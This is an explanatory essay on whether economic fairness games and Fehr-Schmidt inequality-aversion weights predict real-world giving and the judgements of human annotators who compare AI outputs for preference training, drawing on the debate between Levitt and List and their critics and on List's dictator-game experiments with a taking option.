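# Whether laboratory measures of fairness and altruism predict behaviour in the field and the judgements of AI annotators

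## The games, the fairness weights and the annotator's task

People with social preferences care about what other people get or intend, as well as about their own payoff. They will sometimes give up money to help someone else, or to hurt someone who has behaved badly. Economists have studied these preferences since the 1980s, mainly with simple games in which people divide real money with strangers under rules the experimenter sets. Fehr and Charness (2023) review this work in *Social Preferences* and conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind.

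A game of this sort covers very little of life, and most people want to know about behaviour elsewhere. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds in settings other than the one that produced it. Predictive validity is narrower and refers to how well a person's score on a measure predicts what that person does in another setting. Researchers have compared results from the games many times with donations and other conduct outside the laboratory.

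Fairness games might also help predict the judgements of AI annotators, but this newer use has far less evidence behind it. In preference annotation, developers pay people to compare AI systems' outputs and say which is better, then train the systems on the answers. Annotators often disagree. If part of the disagreement comes from stable differences in how much they care about fairness, a short game could in principle predict who will favour which output. Showing that a game predicts donations would not show that it predicts these choices, because donors, unlike annotators, give up their own money.

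### Four games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A selfish player would give nothing, but the survey of games in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) puts the average gift at about a fifth of the sum. Economists interpret the gift as altruism or as a dislike of unequal outcomes.

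In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. Responders often reject offers below a fifth of the money. Economists attribute these rejections to a wish to punish unfairness, and the proposer's offer to fairness.

In the trust game, the first player decides how much of an endowment to send to the second. The experimenter multiplies this amount, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. Economists interpret the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness, or positive reciprocity (repaying kindness with kindness).

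In the public goods game, each member of a group chooses how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common account. In a typical version with four players, each token in the account pays half a token to every member, so contributing a token loses the contributor half a token and gains the group one. Players in a single-round game contribute about half their tokens. Researchers usually attribute this to altruism, fairness or conditional cooperation, which is a willingness to contribute as long as others do.

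These interpretations are less certain than they look in such a list, because each choice depends on both what the player wants and what the player expects of other people. A proposer who offers 40 percent may be fair-minded or may simply expect responders to refuse anything lower. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) calculate in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* that even a completely selfish proposer should offer about a third when facing a plausible mix of responders. The first player in a trust game may send money as an investment. A fair-minded member of a public goods group may contribute nothing because they expect the others to contribute nothing either.

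The dictator game removes the second ingredient, because nobody responds. Researchers who want to measure a person's preferences therefore tend to use allocation tasks, in which the person chooses between ways of dividing money with someone else, or between two other people. Fehr and Charness think the standard games are poorly suited to measuring preferences precisely, and recommend a large set of allocation tasks in which the price of helping or hurting the other person varies across tasks.

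In all these designs, the players are anonymous and usually meet only once, so that they gain nothing from a good reputation. The payoffs are also real. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Economic Games* that anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but a player who wants to look more generous than he is has to pay to do so.

### From choices to fairness weights

To turn choices into a score for each person, economists need a formula for what the person is trying to achieve. The best known is Fehr and Schmidt's. For two people it runs:

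U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is a person's own payoff and y is the other person's. The second term subtracts α times the amount by which the other person is ahead, and the third subtracts β times the amount by which the first person is ahead. Only one of these terms can apply at a time, and both are zero when the payoffs are equal. So α measures aversion to having less than the other person (disadvantageous inequality), and β measures aversion to having more (advantageous inequality). α and β are the fairness weights. They measure how much payoff a person gives up to reduce inequality, and economists estimate them from allocation choices.

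A β of 0.5 describes someone who is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a person who has less. At β = 1, the same person would throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find so implausible that they require β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would give up a dollar to make a person who is ahead lose $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is never larger than α, so that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is never negative. They acknowledge that the second assumption is a simplification, since they believe that some people enjoy being ahead.

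Two choices are enough to show how the estimation works. The payoffs, in Danish kroner, come from an experiment that Epper, Fehr and colleagues ran in Denmark (*Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution*, 2024).

| Division | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 188 | 188 | 188 |
| Ahead | 212 | 112 | 212 − 100β |
| Behind | 212 | 264 | 212 − 52α |

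If a person prefers the equal division to being ahead, 188 must exceed 212 − 100β, so β is above 24/100, or 0.24. The person gives up 24 kroner to close a gap of 100. If the same person also prefers the equal division to being behind, 188 must exceed 212 − 52α, so α is above 24/52, or about 0.46. The person again gives up 24 kroner, this time to close a gap of 52, and the other person loses 76 kroner.

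One choice gives only a bound on β, but a second can narrow the range. If our subject would rather get 212 while the other person gets 112 than have both get 180, then β is below 0.32. Together with the first choice, this puts β between 0.24 and 0.32. Real experiments give each person many such tasks and estimate the weights from all the answers together.

The pair of choices also separates motives that a single choice would confuse. A selfish person takes the 212 both times. An altruist, who values the other's payoff whoever is ahead, takes 188 each in the first choice and the 212 in the second, which gives the other person 264. Someone strongly averse to inequality takes 188 each both times. A spiteful person takes the 212 in the first choice to get ahead, and 188 each in the second to stop the other from getting ahead. The first choice alone would not separate the altruist from the inequality-averse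 person, because both choose the equal division.

Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi that pools 297 estimates of the weights from 41 articles. With the signs used in the formula above (Fehr and Charness reverse the sign of α), the averages are 0.43 for α and 0.34 for β. In dictator experiments alone, they are 0.27 and 0.39. A person with those weights would pay for equality in the first choice but not in the second. In games where the other player can also act, the averages are 0.73 and 0.21, perhaps because players begin to see each other as opponents. Different people took part in different studies, so this does not prove that one person's weights change from game to game, but it does make it risky to treat weights from different games as interchangeable.

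The formula also implies that a dictator with β above 0.5 gives exactly half and that everyone else gives nothing. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, however, about 60 percent of dictators gave something in between. They say that a curved version of the formula, in which each extra unit of advantage bothers the dictator more than the last, would allow for such gifts, and they keep the straight-line version because it is simple.

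In theory, a person's fairness weights carry over from one situation to another, so weights estimated in one game can be used to predict behaviour in a different one. In an ultimatum game over a sum of 1, a responder who accepts a share s of less than half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), and one who rejects it gets zero. The break-even share is therefore α/(1 + 2α), which is 0.24 when α = 24/52. If the theory is right, anyone who chose 188 each over 212 for themselves and 264 for the other person should refuse any ultimatum offer below 24 percent. Fehr and Schmidt themselves proposed estimating each person's weights in one experiment and testing whether the same person behaves accordingly in the next.

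### What an annotator does

Preference annotation also infers hidden preferences from choices, and much of the mathematics is familiar to economists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence of steps.

The annotator's task begins with a prompt and two outputs. In an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on several language models, a user asks who the South African president is. One model outputs only the name Jacob Zuma. Another outputs Cyril Ramaphosa's name and a note that political positions can change. The person judging picks the second, and the dataset records the choice. The details differ between projects. The annotators who worked on Meta's model *Llama 2* (2023) wrote the prompt themselves, then chose between two responses on criteria Meta supplied, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

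The developers then fit a reward model to many of these choices. A reward model is a program, generally a language model with an altered final layer, that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The standard assumption is that the probability of an annotator preferring the first output to the second depends only on d, the first output's score minus the second's, and equals 1/(1 + e^−d). Equal scores give an even chance, a one-point lead gives a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. The developers adjust the model to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible under this formula. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

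Finally, the developers train the AI system itself. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the system's earlier behaviour. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on annotators' choices. Developers now also use AI systems alongside human annotators to compare outputs.

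Fairness weights and reward models are both estimates of a hidden utility, but an economist estimates a separate pair of weights for each person, whereas the standard reward model pools all annotators. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a single reward model cannot always represent annotators faithfully when they differ. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 76 percent agreement among annotators whom OpenAI had screened for agreeing with one another and 63 percent among Anthropic's annotators, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random between two options. That leaves plenty of disagreement to explain, though some unknown part of it comes from carelessness or indecision, which no measure of character could predict.

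Annotators usually have no personal stake in the content they judge. For *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Lerner, Ash and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through two online platforms and showed each of them 20 pairs of social media comments, often toxic. The comments in each pair were alike except for the group they mentioned, such as the religion of the people under discussion. The annotators had to say whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and leave the other. The whole dataset cost about $4,000, including platform commission, so average pay cannot have been much more than four dollars. The task did not involve dividing money, only judging how a moderator should treat other people's words.

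Economists distinguish between stakeholders, such as dictators and responders, whose own payoffs depend on the choice, and spectators, who decide or judge only for others. Most annotators are spectators. Modelling them requires a different utility function, because the only inequality Fehr and Schmidt's players care about is between themselves and others.

Annotators do have an interest in being paid and getting more work, and one who knows that the employer screens for agreement has some reason to guess the majority's answer instead of giving their own. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) asks whether preferences collected in this professional setting transfer to ordinary users. Some comparisons also come from users themselves, as when ChatGPT shows two responses and asks which is better. These users wanted an answer and have a stake in its quality,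 although their choice doesn't affect anyone's income.

### Level, treatment effect and ranking

People who ask whether the games carry over to the outside world may be asking about levels, treatment effects or the ranking of individuals. For levels, the question is whether people in general give away a fifth of their money if dictators in the game do. A treatment effect is the change in behaviour when the experimenter alters one condition, such as whether anyone is watching. If being watched raises giving in the laboratory, does it also raise giving in a church or a shop? For rankings, the question is whether those who give more than others in the game also give more than others elsewhere.

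The answers can differ completely. In each of two imaginary worlds, five people play a dictator game with 100 dollars each, and an economist later observes their donations to charity.

| Person | Gives in the game | Donates, world A | Donates, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Ben | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Carla | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Dev | 40 | 4 | 50 |
| Eva | 50 | 5 | 20 |

In world A, the level does not carry over. The average drops from 30 dollars in the game to 3 outside it, so anyone who used the game to estimate how generous people are would be wrong by a factor of ten. The ranking, however, carries over perfectly. In world B, the average is 30 dollars in both columns, so the level carries over exactly, but a person's gift in the game does not predict that person's donation. A treatment effect could hold in either world. If the presence of an onlooker raised everybody's gift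 by five dollars, both in the game and outside it, that would be a sound and useful finding, but it would not help predict whether Ada or Eva gives more.

Much of the best-known criticism of the games concerns the average level of generosity they measure. Levitt and List, for instance, argue that people behave more generously in a laboratory because they know someone is observing them. That may well be true, but the games could still predict differences between individuals if observation raises everyone's giving by a similar amount. For annotators, the relevant prediction is the one in Fehr and Schmidt's proposal, that a person's behaviour in one situation correlates with the same person's behaviour in another. A developer can already learn how annotators judge on average from their annotations, so a fairness weight would add information only if it ranked annotators by how likely they are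 to favour the more equal of two outputs.

The usual measure of how well a ranking carries over is the correlation coefficient, written r. To compute it, take each person's distance from the average in the first column and divide it by the column's standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely the column's values spread. Do the same for the second column. Multiply each person's two results together and average the products over everyone. When people who are above average in one column tend to be above average in the other, most of the products are positive and so is r. It runs from −1 to 1. In world A it is 1, and in world B it is 0. Because each column enters relative to its own average and spread, r is blind to the level, which is why it suits this purpose. (Strictly, it measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and it can fall short of 1 even when the order of people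 is identical in both columns.)

Correlations between 0 and 1 are easy to overrate. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent. Comparing two people drawn at random may be more telling. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the person who scores higher on the first also scores higher on the second 53 percent of the time when r is 0.1, 60 percent when it is 0.3, and 67 percent when it is 0.5, compared with 50 percent by chance. A developer who used a game with a correlation of 0.3 to guess which of two annotators would lean further towards equal treatment would be wrong four times in ten.

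## The theoretical argument over carrying laboratory results into the field

The claim that an audience inflates generosity in the laboratory rests on a small model of one person making one choice. Levitt and List write the person's utility as a moral term plus a wealth term:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v is the amount of money at stake, and W is the action's effect on the person's wealth. M is the action's moral cost or benefit. It depends on how much the action helps or harms others, which increases with v, on the strength n of the norms and laws against the action, and on the scrutiny s it attracts.

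Norms and scrutiny enter only through M, the moral term. In a choice with no moral side, such as between a stock fund and a bond fund, the person maximises wealth. When the most profitable action is morally questionable, the person gives up some money to avoid it, and gives up more if the norm is strong or somebody is watching. Levitt and List use the model to explain why out-of-town diners tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and why the urge to tip is probably stronger on a first date. They do not claim that the model is original. They wanted to use it to work out the direction in which behaviour in the laboratory should differ from behaviour elsewhere.

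### A person who gives only in the laboratory

Levitt and List do not specify a form for M, so a worked example has to assume one. Suppose Finn has 10 dollars and may give any share p of it to a stranger. His wealth term is the amount he keeps, and his moral term is −K(½ − p)², where K is how much he minds giving less than half. The moral term is zero for an equal split, and his discomfort grows at an increasing rate as his gift falls further below half. Let K be 25 in the laboratory, where a researcher records his choice, and 10 outside, where nobody does.

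| Gift | Keeps | Moral term, laboratory | Utility, laboratory | Moral term, outside | Utility, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6.25 | 3.75 | −2.50 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 9 | −4.00 | 5.00 | −1.60 | 7.40 |
| 2 | 8 | −2.25 | 5.75 | −0.90 | 7.10 |
| 3 | 7 | −1.00 | 6.00 | −0.40 | 6.60 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.25 | 5.75 | −0.10 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |

Finn gives 3 dollars in the laboratory and nothing outside, although the same formula describes him in both places. The best share for him to give is ½ − v/(2K), or zero if that is negative.

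The formula also shows why the prediction about stakes is less certain than the one about scrutiny. If Finn has 20 dollars and K stays at 25, he gives only 10 percent. But K may grow with the sum, because meanness can seem worse when more money is involved, just as people forgive a shoplifter more readily than someone who embezzles millions. If K doubles along with the stakes, Finn gives 30 percent again, and if it more than doubles, he gives a larger share. Levitt and List expect concern for wealth to outweigh moral concern as stakes rise, but they add that it need not.

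Gita's K is 20 whether or not anyone is watching, so she gives 2.50 in both places. Finn gives more than she does in the laboratory but nothing outside it. If the researcher's presence multiplied everyone's K by the same factor, people would rank in the same order in both places, apart from ties among those who drop to zero. How much scrutiny changes the ranking therefore depends on how much people differ in their sensitivity to it. Levitt and List let M vary from person to person, but their predictions are about how a given person's behaviour changes with the conditions. *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) uses a newer version in which utility is a weighted average of income and morality, and the weight on morality rises when people know that someone is studying them. That weight is the same for everybody, so this version doesn't account for the difference between Finn and Gita.

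### Which differences would change the order of people

The first difference Levitt and List describe between the laboratory and most of life is scrutiny. Participants know that a researcher is recording what they do, and one psychologist quoted in the paper compared the relationship between researcher and participant to that between a drill sergeant and a trainee. Anonymity is part of the same factor, since it determines whether the researcher or another player can connect a choice with a name. Less anonymity should raise giving for nearly everyone, but it should change how people rank against one another only to the extent that some resemble Finn and others Gita. Workers on a British fruit farm showed a hint of Finn's behaviour. Their pay scheme meant that one worker's extra effort hurt the others, and they took account of this only when colleagues could see how much they were picking.

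Context is a more likely cause of reordering. Researchers control the instructions, but players bring their own ideas of what the game resembles. When anthropologists and economists ran the same games in 15 small-scale societies, the Orma of Kenya recognised the public goods game as a harambee, the collection a community holds to build a school or a road, and gave generously. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, proposers in the ultimatum game made low offers and responders often refused them. Most people in a village may make the same association, and their scores would then shift together. In a mixed pool of online participants, one person may think of charity and another of haggling, and their scores will then differ even if they care equally about fairness.

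Stakes can also change how people rank in a game, because the same sum matters more to some than to others. Chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy in a trust game than Costa Rican students were. Levitt and List suggest that this may be because the sums were so small for the executives that acting decently cost them almost nothing. If so, rich people will score higher in a game with a fixed sum than poorer people with the same principles.

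Selection works differently, because it affects who plays without changing how each player chooses. Levitt and List suspect that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually cooperative. List invited sports-card dealers to a laboratory study, and those who declined later treated customers somewhat worse than those who accepted, though the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Such selection biases the average score. It doesn't change how the remaining people rank, but it can make their scores more alike, which usually lowers a correlation. Running the game with working annotators would remove part of the problem, because the players would then come from the group whose judgements a developer wants to predict.

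Restricted choices probably do the most to change how people rank by generosity between the laboratory and the field. In a dictator game, a player can show kindness only by giving money. Outside the laboratory, one kind person donates and another volunteers, so a researcher who counts only donations will rank the volunteer near the bottom. People can also avoid being asked, for example by crossing the road to avoid a beggar, so those who share only when they can't avoid the request will fall below those who would have shared anyway. The short length of a game, about an hour, causes a similar problem. In one field study, workers who had received a gift from their employer worked considerably harder for the first few hours but no harder over the following days. If some workers' gratitude lasts longer than others', an hour is too short to show the difference.

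Levitt and List expect these factors to make people more generous outside the laboratory than in it when they deal with family or close friends, or act in front of their children or a television audience. They expect much less generosity in financial markets, where the sums are large, the traders are anonymous, and people with strong social preferences may hire someone else to trade for them.

They briefly discuss whether individuals rank the same in the laboratory and outside it. They cite work from the 1920s which found that the people who cheat in one situation are not the people who cheat in another. If the same is true of generosity, they reason, either there is no general trait called social preferences or people see one situation as relevant to those preferences and the other as irrelevant. They say they know of no evidence that people with strong social preferences in the laboratory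 behave similarly outside it, which is odd because a few pages earlier they mention a study of donations that found some correlation. Whether the ranking holds is an empirical question that their model cannot answer.

### The card dealers

The most discussed evidence in the argument came from List's experiments with the sports-card dealers. He used the gift exchange game, in which a buyer offers a price and a seller then chooses the quality of the goods. Better quality costs the seller more, so a selfish seller takes the money and supplies the worst. In the laboratory, experienced dealers supplied better quality to buyers who offered more, as students do. They did the same in a second laboratory version with real baseball cards, which professionals later graded for condition.

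List then sent buyers to the dealers' stands at a card show to offer various prices for cards of various qualities. The dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When they believed that a customer could not have the card graded, or was unlikely to come back, higher offers did little to improve the quality of the cards they supplied. According to a column on the economics website VoxEU, once an independent grading service was available, dealers did supply better cards for higher offers, especially local dealers with a reputation to gain. Levitt and List conclude that the social preferences seen in the laboratory were weaker in the market, even among the same traders.

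Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) report in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that defenders of the laboratory often answered that the sports-card market may itself reveal little about other markets. They also summarise the experimental economist Colin Camerer's 2010 reply to Levitt and List. Camerer thought the factors Levitt and List name affect behaviour less than they suggest. He also argued that researchers who want an experiment to resemble a particular setting can relax all of these factors except observation, which the rules protecting human subjects generally require. He found no evidence that experiments designed to resemble a setting fail to generalise to it.

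That last claim applies only to experiments designed to match a target setting, and the standard dictator game resembles hardly anything people do. A developer could build a game that resembles annotation, but it would differ from the games behind most of the published fairness weights.

The card-dealer result also provides little evidence about individuals, because it concerns the average link between price and quality in the laboratory and at the show. Even if that link disappeared at the show, the dealer who was kindest in the laboratory could still have cheated customers least.

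### What control buys

*Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences* (Falk and Heckman, 2009) defends laboratory experiments on the ground that gift exchange is hard to isolate in ordinary workplaces. Well-paid employees may work hard out of gratitude, but firms that pay well may also be larger or attract abler people, and employees who expect to stay have reputations to protect. In the laboratory, the experimenter fixes the payoffs, the order of moves and the number of encounters, and sees exactly how much effort each worker chooses. Workers still put in more effort for higher wages when there is no later round and no penalty for low effort, which selfishness cannot explain.

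Their reply to the charge of unrealism uses a general formula, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N), where Y is an outcome such as effort and the Xs are everything that influences it. An experiment varies X₁, say the wage, and holds the rest fixed. The effect of X₁ depends on where the other causes are fixed, unless its contribution simply adds to theirs. Even if it does, the effect of a given raise depends on the starting wage unless the relationship between wage and effort is a straight line. If both conditions hold, the effect is the same everywhere, and a laboratory will find it as well as a field study will. If either fails, an experiment on students in a laboratory gives the effect under one set of conditions, and an experiment on card dealers at a show gives it under another. Hospitals have a third set of conditions, and nothing guarantees that the card show is closer to it than the laboratory is.

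This refutes the idea that field data are better simply because they come from the field. Falk and Heckman's answers on the separate factors are not equally good. Their answer on stakes is convincing, because gift exchange survived in an experiment that paid the equivalent of three months' income, and most everyday decisions involve small sums anyway. They call scrutiny a minor problem in many experiments, especially in rich, interactive ones such as markets. The dictator game is neither rich nor interactive, so this answer offers little reassurance about the allocation tasks that economists use to estimate fairness weights.

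Laboratory control helps isolate a treatment effect, but a fairness weight has to predict a ranking. Falk and Heckman, who defend laboratory experiments, count individual preferences among the background variables. Predicting a person's behaviour from a fairness weight requires treating the preference as the cause of interest and the setting as background, and the laboratory cannot randomly assign preferences. For this purpose, Falk and Heckman recommend measuring people's preferences in experiments and relating them to the same people's behaviour in the field.

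### Directions and magnitudes

Camerer distinguished experiments that address policy questions from those that look for general principles. The first kind needs results that hold in a particular setting, but he argued that for the second kind it is irrelevant whether laboratory results generalise to the field. Kessler and Vesterlund disagree, because a principle that held only in the laboratory would not be general. They propose a weaker standard, under which the direction of an effect should carry over but its size need not, since most experimenters only want to know whether a change raises or lowers something. In Falk and Heckman's formula, the direction carries over as long as Y always moves the same way when X₁ rises and no difference in the background reverses the relationship.

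Kessler and Vesterlund use the example of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated what the prize is worth. In experiments with students, adding bidders raised the seller's revenue, and publishing information about the prize lowered it. Oil executives would presumably overbid by different amounts than students, but Kessler and Vesterlund expect both effects to go in the same direction.

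Kessler and Vesterlund also report a case in which a laboratory result failed to carry over to the field. In an all-pay auction everyone pays their bid, including the losers, and both theory and laboratory experiments implied that charities would raise more this way than by other methods. In the field they raised less, because many potential donors stayed away, whereas the laboratory studies had assumed that everyone takes part. Kessler and Vesterlund blame a faulty model of the situation rather than the laboratory method, and maintain that none of the disputed differences between laboratory and field has been shown to reverse an effect. This seems too generous, because if every reversal is put down to the experimenter's model, no reversal could ever count against the method. Levitt and List had also already listed the freedom to stay away among the things the laboratory removes.

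Still, the two camps largely agree about treatment effects. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List (2013) reply that the 2007 critique concerned levels and point estimates, and that laboratories are well suited to finding the direction of an effect. They add that an experiment measures the effect only on people who agreed to take part, and those who refused might have responded differently. For example, parents who expect a preschool programme to help their child are more likely to enrol, and if they are right, the programme will look more effective than it would be for other families. Al-Ubaydli and List prefer natural field experiments, in which people go about their normal activities without knowing they are being studied and so cannot decline to take part.

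List has since expressed the argument as an equation, in which the laboratory's estimate of an average treatment effect differs from the one in the natural setting by the sum of four gaps, from the population, the artificial environment, scrutiny and participation. A natural field experiment has none of these gaps for the people it covers. But its results may not carry over to other places and times, as when a retailer has to apply results from customers in Atlanta in 2026 to Phoenix in 2030. It also cannot by itself show whether a fairness weight predicts anything, because the people in it have not played the game.

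Al-Ubaydli and List say the laboratory is poorly suited to estimating deep structural parameters, which include fairness weights. Kessler and Vesterlund defend the laboratory, but they also doubt that estimates of concern for others carry over to the field. They compare predicting all of a person's giving from one measured preference to predicting a shopper's demand for every good from the demand for one. Camerer was more optimistic about some parameters. He found that estimates of loss aversion and of the preference for immediate rewards differed about as much within the laboratory, and within the field, as between the two. Neither of these, however, is a preference about other people. List now describes the laboratory as the right place to measure a social-preference parameter, because a researcher can impose the conditions the theory assumes only there. His claim is about measuring the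 parameter correctly within the theory, and it leaves open whether the parameter predicts anything outside the laboratory.

The shopping analogy is a good argument against applying a number measured in the laboratory to the field, but a weaker one against expecting people to rank in a similar order in both. A household's demand for wine can't be used to work out how much cheese it buys, but households that spend more on one may well tend to spend more on the other. Neither Kessler and Vesterlund nor Levitt and List offer a theoretical reason why the corresponding correlation for fairness should be zero, and nobody on the other side offers a theoretical reason why it should be large.

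### Preferences under constraints

Anthropologists who take games into villages have a different answer to the complaint that games are unrealistic. In *Preferences and constraints*, Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) point out that people often cannot act on their preferences in daily life, because they may have nothing to spare or custom may oblige them to share whatever a relative requests. When people allocate the researcher's money in private, much of this pressure is removed, so their choices can reveal what they would do if they could. On this view, a difference between the game and daily life is sometimes what the researcher wants to see.

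In Bolivia, for instance, the Tsimane' rarely meet members of other ethnic groups, so researchers can learn little from observation alone about how the Tsimane' would treat outsiders. One of the researchers showed Tsimane' participants photographs of strangers and let them allocate coins. Participants were 60 percent less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they believed had good access to markets, and in interviews they often said they preferred to give to people in greater need. A researcher who had only observed them might have attributed the lack of contact to discrimination or poor transport.

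Other games restore the constraints that anonymity removes. In Fiji, participants saw photographs of people from their own community and could give them coins, take coins from them or pay to reduce what they received. Compared with people in neighbouring communities who had played the usual anonymous versions, these participants were two to three times as likely to relate the games to their daily lives. They were also more generous and more punitive.

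Pisor and colleagues are right that a game can only be valid or invalid for a particular purpose. But their distinction between constrained and private preferences would also make it easy to excuse any result, because researchers could say that a game measured constrained preferences if it predicted behaviour and private ones if it didn't. Researchers can avoid this by saying beforehand which kind they mean to measure and what it should predict. A private game may be less of a handicap for studying annotation than for studying village life, because an annotator working alone has no relatives to satisfy and no money of their own at stake. However, the developer's guidelines are a constraint that no standard game includes.

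### What would settle it, and where the question has moved

Levitt and List's argument about levels still holds, because none of the replies gives a reason to treat the average gift in a dictator game as an estimate of how much people give away elsewhere. Falk and Heckman's point also holds, and there is no more reason to generalise from the card show than from the laboratory. To show that a particular level measured in the laboratory is wrong, critics need to compare two tasks that differ in only one respect, with samples large enough to rule out chance. Camerer's side would need the same kind of comparison to show that the gap disappears.

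Such evidence cannot show whether people who rank high in the laboratory also rank high in the field, because that requires following the same people across settings. If scores fail to predict field behaviour, the critics would still have to show that the game measured each person consistently and that the field behaviour called on the same motive. A scrutiny experiment could help the critics if it found that the most generous participants were also the most affected by an audience. The defenders need a reproducible correlation between individuals' game scores and their field behaviour or, for annotators, their judgements.

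The newest contribution is *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* (2026), by Ernst Fehr, co-author of the fairness formula, and Keyu Wu. Fehr and Wu treat it as largely settled that people have fairness preferences strong enough to affect behaviour. They want researchers to study how institutions such as firms, laws and customs lead people to act on those preferences. An institution can also mask them entirely. In a competitive market, a fair-minded person may behave just like a selfish one, so selfish behaviour among traders is weak evidence about what they want.

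Institutions also influence whom people compare themselves with. In a two-player game, the experimenter chooses the other player, and the comparison between the two is built into the fairness formula. An employee may instead compare themselves with teammates, others in the same occupation or the whole country. Fehr and Wu cite research in which people judged inequality among their co-workers and educational peers to be considerably more unfair than inequality overall. If a company publishes everyone's pay, it may change what its employees resent without changing how much they care about fairness.

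Not everyone wants equality, either. Fehr and Wu distinguish several fairness ideals, including the egalitarian, the meritocratic (rewards should follow effort or contribution) and the libertarian (any result of voluntary exchange is fair). They suspect that many people hold more than one ideal and that the setting determines which they apply. When someone behaves differently in a new setting, it is therefore hard to tell whether they are applying a different ideal or giving the same one a different weight. For example, workers may object to unequal bonuses because they dislike inequality itself or because they think the firm measured performance badly. The weight workers put on inequality would predict the first objection but could easily miss the second, because workers who distrust the measurement might accept larger differences in pay if they trusted it.

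## Experiments that change one feature of the game

A dictator game ends after one decision, so a researcher can easily change a single rule, run the game again with new players and see whether people give more or less. Economists have changed what dictators may choose, where the money comes from, who can find out what they did and whether anyone gets paid. They have also run the game with people who did not know they were in an experiment.

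### A chance to take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) ran four versions of the dictator game with students at the University of Maryland, each of whom played only one version. In the give-only version, every player received $5, and each dictator received another $5 and could give any part of it to a partner in another room. The take-$1 version also let dictators take $1 from their partner, and the take-$5 version let them take up to $5. The earned-money version had the same options as take-$5, but players first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity appeal.

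| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Take $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Take $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A negative average means that dictators took more than they gave. Nicholas Bardsley had already run a similar experiment, though he published it a year later, in 2008. His dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and according to List, the option to take also made them less willing to give.

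The drop in the share of dictators who gave, from 71 to 35 percent, is hard to explain if people care only about who ends up with what. Suppose Hana would rather pass $2.50 to her partner than pass nothing. The chance to take a dollar changes neither outcome. She might now take the dollar if she likes that best, but she has no reason to switch to passing nothing. Yet that seems to be roughly what happened. List's averages imply that only about ten of the 46 dictators took the dollar, so around twenty, or 43 percent, passed nothing, compared with 29 percent in the give-only version. The samples are too small for that rise to prove much on its own, but the fall in giving is statistically significant.

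List's explanation is that players infer from the menu of choices which norm applies. In the give-only version, passing nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do, and an authority figure has just handed over the money and asked about sharing it. Once taking is possible, passing nothing looks moderate. He does not conclude that people are simply selfish, because at least half the dictators in the take-$5 version took less than they could have. Another explanation may be that dictators who see taking on the menu infer that they have a right to the partner's money too.

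Whatever the reason, this is a problem for fairness weights. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, passing nothing leaves Hana with $10 and her partner with $5, which gives her a utility of 10 − 5β, where β is her fairness weight. Passing $2.50 leaves them with $7.50 each, a utility of 7.5. If Hana passes $2.50 in the give-only version but nothing in the take-$1 version, her first choice implies a β above 0.5 and her second a β below 0.5. Both calculations are correct, so the estimated β depends on the options she was given as well as on Hana herself.

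The same is true of a group's average. An economist who fitted the formula to the give-only students and then to the take-$1 students would find the second group much less averse to being ahead, although both groups came from the same university in the same term. To apply either average elsewhere, the economist would need to know which menu the new situation resembles, and the formula provides no way to determine that.

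### Money that somebody earned

The take-$5 and earned-money versions offered exactly the same final payoffs, so a formula that contains only those payoffs predicts the same choices in both. But in the earned-money version, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. Earning the money made people slightly less likely to give and far less likely to take. A belief that everyone should keep what they had worked for explains this more simply than an increase in selfishness does.

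That account also bears on the best-known experiment with earned money, *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002). Dictators divided money they had earned, and not even the experimenter could tell who gave what. Under these conditions, 95 percent gave nothing. In an earlier anonymous game with money from the experimenter, about 40 percent shared some of it. Raising the stakes made little difference. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (Buchanan, 2017) gives the share who kept everything as 97 percent when the money was earned, the sum was large and the dictator was anonymous.

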